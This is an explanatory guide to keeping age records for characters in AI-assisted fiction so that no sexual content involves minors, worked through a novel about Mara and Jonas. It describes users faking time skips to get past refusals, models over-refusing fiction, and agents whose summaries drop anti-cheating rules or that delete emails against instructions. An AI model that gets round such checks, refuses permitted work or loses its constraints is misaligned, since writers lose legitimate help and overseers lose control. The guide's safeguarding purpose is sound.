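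1. For each character, record the year of birth, the year of the scene, the bodily age, the mental age, and the source of each.
2. Update the record at every spell, body swap, flashback or time skip.
3. If any character who is present or described is under 18 in body or mind, write no sexual or romantic-sexual content that involves them.
4. If an age is unclear, or the signs conflict, treat the character as a minor.

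### Filling in the record

Suppose a novel is about Mara, born in 1996, who runs a boatyard, and Jonas, born in 2014, who works there on Saturdays. In 2030 she is 34 and he is 16. In chapter 3 a cursed boat gives Mara a nine-year-old's body but leaves her mind alone, and the curse lasts for three chapters. Her record in chapter 3 might look like this:

| Entry | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 1996 | Her skipper's licence in chapter 1 |
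| Year of the scene | 2030 | The chapter heading |
| Bodily age | 9 | The description of the curse |
| Mental age | 34 | She still prices repairs and argues with the bank |
| What ends the change | The boat sinks | The inscription on its hull |

The sources help when two entries disagree. If Jonas, who is 16, lies to a barman that he is 19, the record should list 19 as his claim and leave his age at 16. The last entry isn't strictly part of step 1, but it lists what the model should look for before making Mara 34 again.

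Jonas could be 17 or 18 in 2032, depending on his birthday, so the record should give his age as 17 until the text places the scene after his birthday. For a fantasy novel with no calendar, the record can count years from any fixed event, such as the king's death. In a roleplay, the user's character needs a record too.

### Mara and Jonas on one timeline

The table follows the order in which the novel tells the story. "Possible" means the app's ordinary rules for adult characters apply, which may still prohibit the content.

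| Chapters | Year | Mara | Jonas | Sexual content | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2030 | 34 | 16 | Possible for Mara, refuse for Jonas | She is an adult and he is a minor |
| 3–5 | 2030 | Body 9, mind 34 | 16 | Refuse for both | Mara has a child's body until the boat sinks |
| 6 | 2011 | 15 | Not yet born | Refuse | The whole chapter is a flashback to Mara's girlhood |
| 7 | 2030 | 34 | 16 | Possible for Mara, refuse for Jonas | The curse has ended, but Jonas is no older |
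| 8 | 2040 | 44 | 26 | Possible for both | Ten years have passed, and the chapter shows Jonas living as an adult |
| 9 | 2040, with memories of 2030 | 44 | 26, remembered at 16 | Possible for Jonas at 26, refuse for Jonas as remembered | The memory describes a minor |

The model decides which age applies separately for each character. Mara and her husband, Emil, can have a love scene in chapter 7 even though the novel has a 16-year-old boy in it, provided the boy isn't involved in the scene.

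A child who is in the room during a sex scene counts as involved in it. The model should move the child out of the scene or leave the sex out, as with the re-edited sequence in *Poor Things*. A line that only mentions Jonas, such as one saying he has the day off, doesn't make him present.

The record also helps catch ordinary mistakes. Jonas was born in 2014, so if he appears in the 2011 flashback, either a date is wrong or the model has written the scene as if it were a later year.

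### When the text gives no age

Step 4 is mainly for characters who show some sign of childhood, and for those the story showed as children and hasn't clearly aged since. A model that applied it too literally would be useless to novelists, because most fiction never gives an adult's age. A widow who captains a ferry doesn't need a stated age, because everything about her life is an adult's.

Some characters have only a first name and no stated age. Before writing a love scene, the model can ask the writer how old they are. If nothing in the story suggests a child, it can instead write them as adults, with jobs and homes of their own.

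The fan-fiction archive AO3, by contrast, assumes that a character is 18 or older unless something indicates otherwise. Its reviewers consider stated ages and contextual clues, such as a story being clearly set at a time when the character was underage. A reader would recognise Mara's flashback from the same kind of clue. Authors who worry about a misreading can give the age in the tags, the notes or the story.

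That default suits an archive, where the works already exist and reviewers are deciding on warnings, so a wrong guess may leave a story without a label. When a model is writing the story, a wrong guess produces the forbidden passage itself, so there is more reason to check first.

### When an adult remembers being young

Chapter 6 could be in the first person, with Mara at 34 telling the reader about 2011. She can use an adult's vocabulary, judge her younger self and know how the summer will end, but the girl on the jetty is still 15. "I" refers to both of them, so a model has to determine the age from whom the sentence describes and when. If it uses only the speaker's age, the result will be wrong for the scene on the jetty.

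Couples in romance novels have often loved each other since they were 15. A model can include that detail because it describes a teenage attachment without sexualising it. A love scene that stays with the couple at 34 is about two adults. If the scene turns to what attracted them physically at 15, the model should leave that part out and keep the rest.

The same applies to other people's memories. In chapter 8 Jonas is 26 and can have a lover. If she met him when he was 16, she can remember that he was always late and couldn't tie a bowline, but she can't remember him sexually, because he is 16 in the memory. The police officer in the Mastrosa case objected to a passage with this kind of sexual memory.

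### Time skips, real and pretended

The skip to 2040 works because it changes Jonas's life as well as his age. He pilots ships into the harbour, pays rent and has fallen out with his landlord. If the writer instead changed 16 to 26 and left everything else alone, Jonas would still do homework at the boatyard and need permission to stay out late. The signs of his age would conflict, and under step 4 he would still be a minor. JanitorAI treats aged-up characters the same way. The writer would have to rewrite him as a man of 26, because repeating his stated age wouldn't change the result.

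A harder case is a roleplay that has followed Jonas at 16 for an hour. The user then writes only that ten years have passed and asks for a sexual scene with him. Jonas would now be 26, but the model should decline because the skip does nothing in the story except permit that scene. Almost everything in the model's context also describes a boy of 16, so the supposed adult is likely to talk and behave like him.

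ISEKAI ZERO treats similar tactics as serious violations and permanently bans creators who design a non-sexual story with underage characters to enable sexual play.

An honest novelist could type the same message, and a model can't reliably tell the two apart by guessing at motives, but it can look at what the story has established. The skip is probably genuine if the writer's outline has included a part set in 2040 from the beginning, and probably not if it comes straight after a refusal and nothing else changes. Either way, the model can offer to write Jonas's life at 26 first, starting with a night shift in the harbour. If the story stays there and becomes one about a grown man, a later romance would involve an adult.

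A patient user could go along with the night shift as one more pretext, and no rule based on the text can fully prevent that. The model can still stop if traits of the 16-year-old boy reappear in the man's speech, body or surroundings, or if the user keeps steering the story back to the boy.

A company that doesn't want its model to make this judgement can follow ISEKAI ZERO and rule out sexual content throughout any story that includes a minor. That seems the better choice for a romance chat app, where users can easily type a time skip and there is rarely an outline. In a manuscript tool, the rule would restrict too many ordinary novels that follow people from school into middle age.

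### What writers can still do

The four steps restrict only one kind of content, so most stories about changing ages need few changes. In a body-swap comedy, a mother can sit her daughter's maths exam while the daughter chairs her mother's meeting. Family comedies rarely include the romantic scenes that a swap rules out.

Mara's three chapters as a nine-year-old can be funny or frightening. Customers can ask to speak to a grown-up. Emil is still her husband, and he can worry about her, quarrel with her about the curse and cut up her dinner by mistake, but their affection in these chapters has to be the kind a family shows a child.

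The model can also still write stories about growing up. Jonas can make his first real friend at the boatyard, be mortified when his voice breaks, or spend a week composing a message to a girl he likes. A first crush is part of being 16, and the model can write about his nerves and embarrassment without dwelling on anyone's body.

Fiction can address abuse and its aftermath, but these subjects need more care. JanitorAI's guidelines allow an adult character's backstory to mention childhood sexual abuse, as long as it doesn't describe specific acts. ISEKAI ZERO may allow survivors' backstories and stories of recovery with a content warning, and distinguishes between sexual violence that a story "explores" and sexual violence that it "facilitates".

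A novel can treat abuse in more detail than a line of backstory without becoming graphic. If someone abused Mara in 2011, the book could cover the evening she told her aunt, the teacher who had noticed and done nothing, the trial, and the panic she still feels at 34 when a customer locks the office door. These scenes could make the harm unmistakable without showing the acts. An invented survivor's story can follow the same limits as the non-graphic personal accounts that OpenAI allows.

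Some platforms prohibit more than step 3 does. ISEKAI ZERO's guide says that its tag for stories with minors blocks only sexual activity and leaves horror, violence and dark themes available. Elsewhere, the guide tells creators not to simulate parental abuse or depict violence towards underage characters. These passages are hard to reconcile, and the stricter one would exclude a non-sexual novel about a boy with a violent father, which step 3 would not.

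### What refusing too much costs

Refusals are easy for a company to defend because they produce no chapter that could be published. But they still harm the writer, who may cut the flashback that explains her heroine or move the manuscript to a tool with weaker safeguards. If she is writing about her own abuse, she may also take a refusal to mean that her history is indecent.

Few figures have been published on how often models refuse to write fiction. Li and colleagues gave models the same 2,000 story prompts, recorded how many stories each model completed, and attributed the missing ones to safety filters. Grok 4 completed all 2,000, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode missed 10, GPT-4o missed 226, and MiniMax-M1 missed 284. GPT-5 therefore completed at least 216 of the stories that GPT-4o, from the same company, did not.

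This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many of GPT-4o's refusals were unnecessary. The researchers didn't check whether individual refusals were justified or say how many of the prompts involved children or sex. A perfect score isn't necessarily good, because a model with weak safeguards would also complete every story.

### Declining one turn and continuing the story

A model can refuse one scene and still keep writing the book. If the writer asks for a romantic night between Mara and Emil in chapter 4, when she has a nine-year-old's body, the model can say in one sentence that it will leave out romance until the curse ends, then continue the story. In its version, Emil sleeps on the sofa, and in the morning a school inspector arrives and asks why a child is dismantling an outboard motor.

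The reply should name the scene and the reason, because "I can't help with that" doesn't tell the writer whether the problem is the curse, the marriage or the whole novel. It shouldn't accuse her of anything, since most people who ask for such a scene have probably forgotten that the curse affects it, or think of Mara as 34, as Mara herself does.

The model has to replace the sexual event with a nonsexual one, not just fade to black. If the chapter cuts from a closed bedroom door to breakfast, the reader still understands that something sexual happened while Mara had a child's body. The same cut would be fine for two adults in chapter 7.

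The model should also stop refusing once the reason for refusing is gone. Once the boat sinks and Mara is 34 again, it should treat a request for a love scene like any other request about adults, without making the writer argue for it. Similarly, when a character's appearance is ambiguous, ISEKAI ZERO's moderators first give the creator guidance on revising the character, and apply the most severe penalties only if the creator ignores it.

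But if a user keeps asking for sexual content about the same child in different words, the model should stop suggesting alternatives within that storyline, because each new scene gives the user material for the next attempt.

### An age record that survives summaries

In a long story, the model may no longer have the text of the curse when the writer asks for the scene with Emil. Whether the model still has Mara's age depends on how the app shortens the story.

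An app that summarises repeatedly can quickly lose a rule. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating and let them summarise their own work whenever it grew too long. The agents were explicitly told to keep the constraints in their summaries, but on average the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule never came back.

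The models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 of the three rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information required to continue the task, which doesn't include the prohibitions. Summaries of fiction may differ, but Mara's bodily age is at similar risk of being left out if the plot makes sense without it.

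Summarising earlier, in smaller pieces, only partly helps. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of short sessions kept far more of the user's instructions, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of conversations. But smaller pieces mean more summaries, and Salle and colleagues found that the losses build up with each one.

Keeping the record outside the summary avoids both problems. In Wang and colleagues' design, a small model reads each user message and copies any standing instruction into a list, which the system attaches to every summary. In a two-option test, models chose correctly about 54% of the time without the list, barely better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with it. The small model took at most 13 seconds to read 100,000 tokens of conversation.

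An age record would need two changes to that design. First, the program that updates ages has to read both the user's messages and the main model's. The small model read only the user's, which is sensible for instructions, but in a story the main model may write the passage where the curse appears. Second, because the original list only grows, each entry has to include the scene it applies to, and one entry has to be marked as current.

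A simple app could store the record as a short file and send it with every request. It could also let the writer see and correct the file, since she knows the story's timeline better than any program could infer it. The app should still accept only corrections that match the story.

### Checking the whole story

Li and colleagues found that contradictions about dates tend to come long after the original fact. In a 9,000-word story, the date would appear on average around word 2,000 and the contradiction around word 4,400. A filter that reads only the newest message can easily miss the contradiction, because the later passage may not look wrong by itself.

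Rereading everything before every reply would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that an agent can keep its full history in storage but acts on a shortened version, because it would otherwise have to process the whole history again at each step. A story app can compromise by searching the stored text only when an age affects the decision. Useful times to search are after each summary, whenever a character's age may have changed, and before the first romantic or sexual passage involving a character.

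The app should label each stored passage with the scene's year, so that a search during the 2011 flashback can leave out passages about Mara's later life. It should also put the question of age to a model that isn't playing a character, as the role-play experiments suggest.

That separate model needs only the record, the recent text and the search results, and it can return two ages, a source for each and a decision. If it can't find a source, the app should ask the writer.

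An automatic check deserves more trust when it finds a problem than when it finds nothing. When Li and colleagues' checker reported an error in their test stories, it was right about 88% of the time, but it missed nearly half of the planted errors. If a check flags Mara's age, that is a good reason to stop and look. The model writing the story still has to apply step 3 itself, because a check that finds nothing is weak evidence that the scene is safe.

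### When the model notices its own mistake

If the model loses track of the curse, begins a romantic scene in chapter 4, and notices halfway through that Mara has a nine-year-old's body, it should stop immediately, even mid-paragraph. One plain sentence is enough to say that Mara is physically a child in this chapter and that the model shouldn't have written the scene. It can then correct the mistake and resume from the last point before it. It shouldn't quote or describe the passage while apologising.

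The age has to come from the story as it stood when the scene began. If the model changed the story to make the scene acceptable, for instance by announcing that the boat sank an hour earlier, that would also be a pretext, supplied by the model instead of the user.

An apology may not be enough to prevent a repeat, because the mistaken passage remains in the context window. Wang and colleagues tested an email agent with an instruction that summaries often dropped. After they reminded the agent of the instruction, it still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. An app should therefore correct the age, remove the mistaken passage from the text it sends to the model, and keep that passage out of later summaries.

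Models will also make the opposite mistake. If the age in the record is still nine in chapter 7, the model may refuse a love scene between Mara and Emil, who are both adults again. When the writer points out that the boat sank at the end of chapter 5, the model should check, say it was wrong, and write the scene as far as the app allows. It should also correct the record so the writer doesn't have to explain the sinking again in the next scene.
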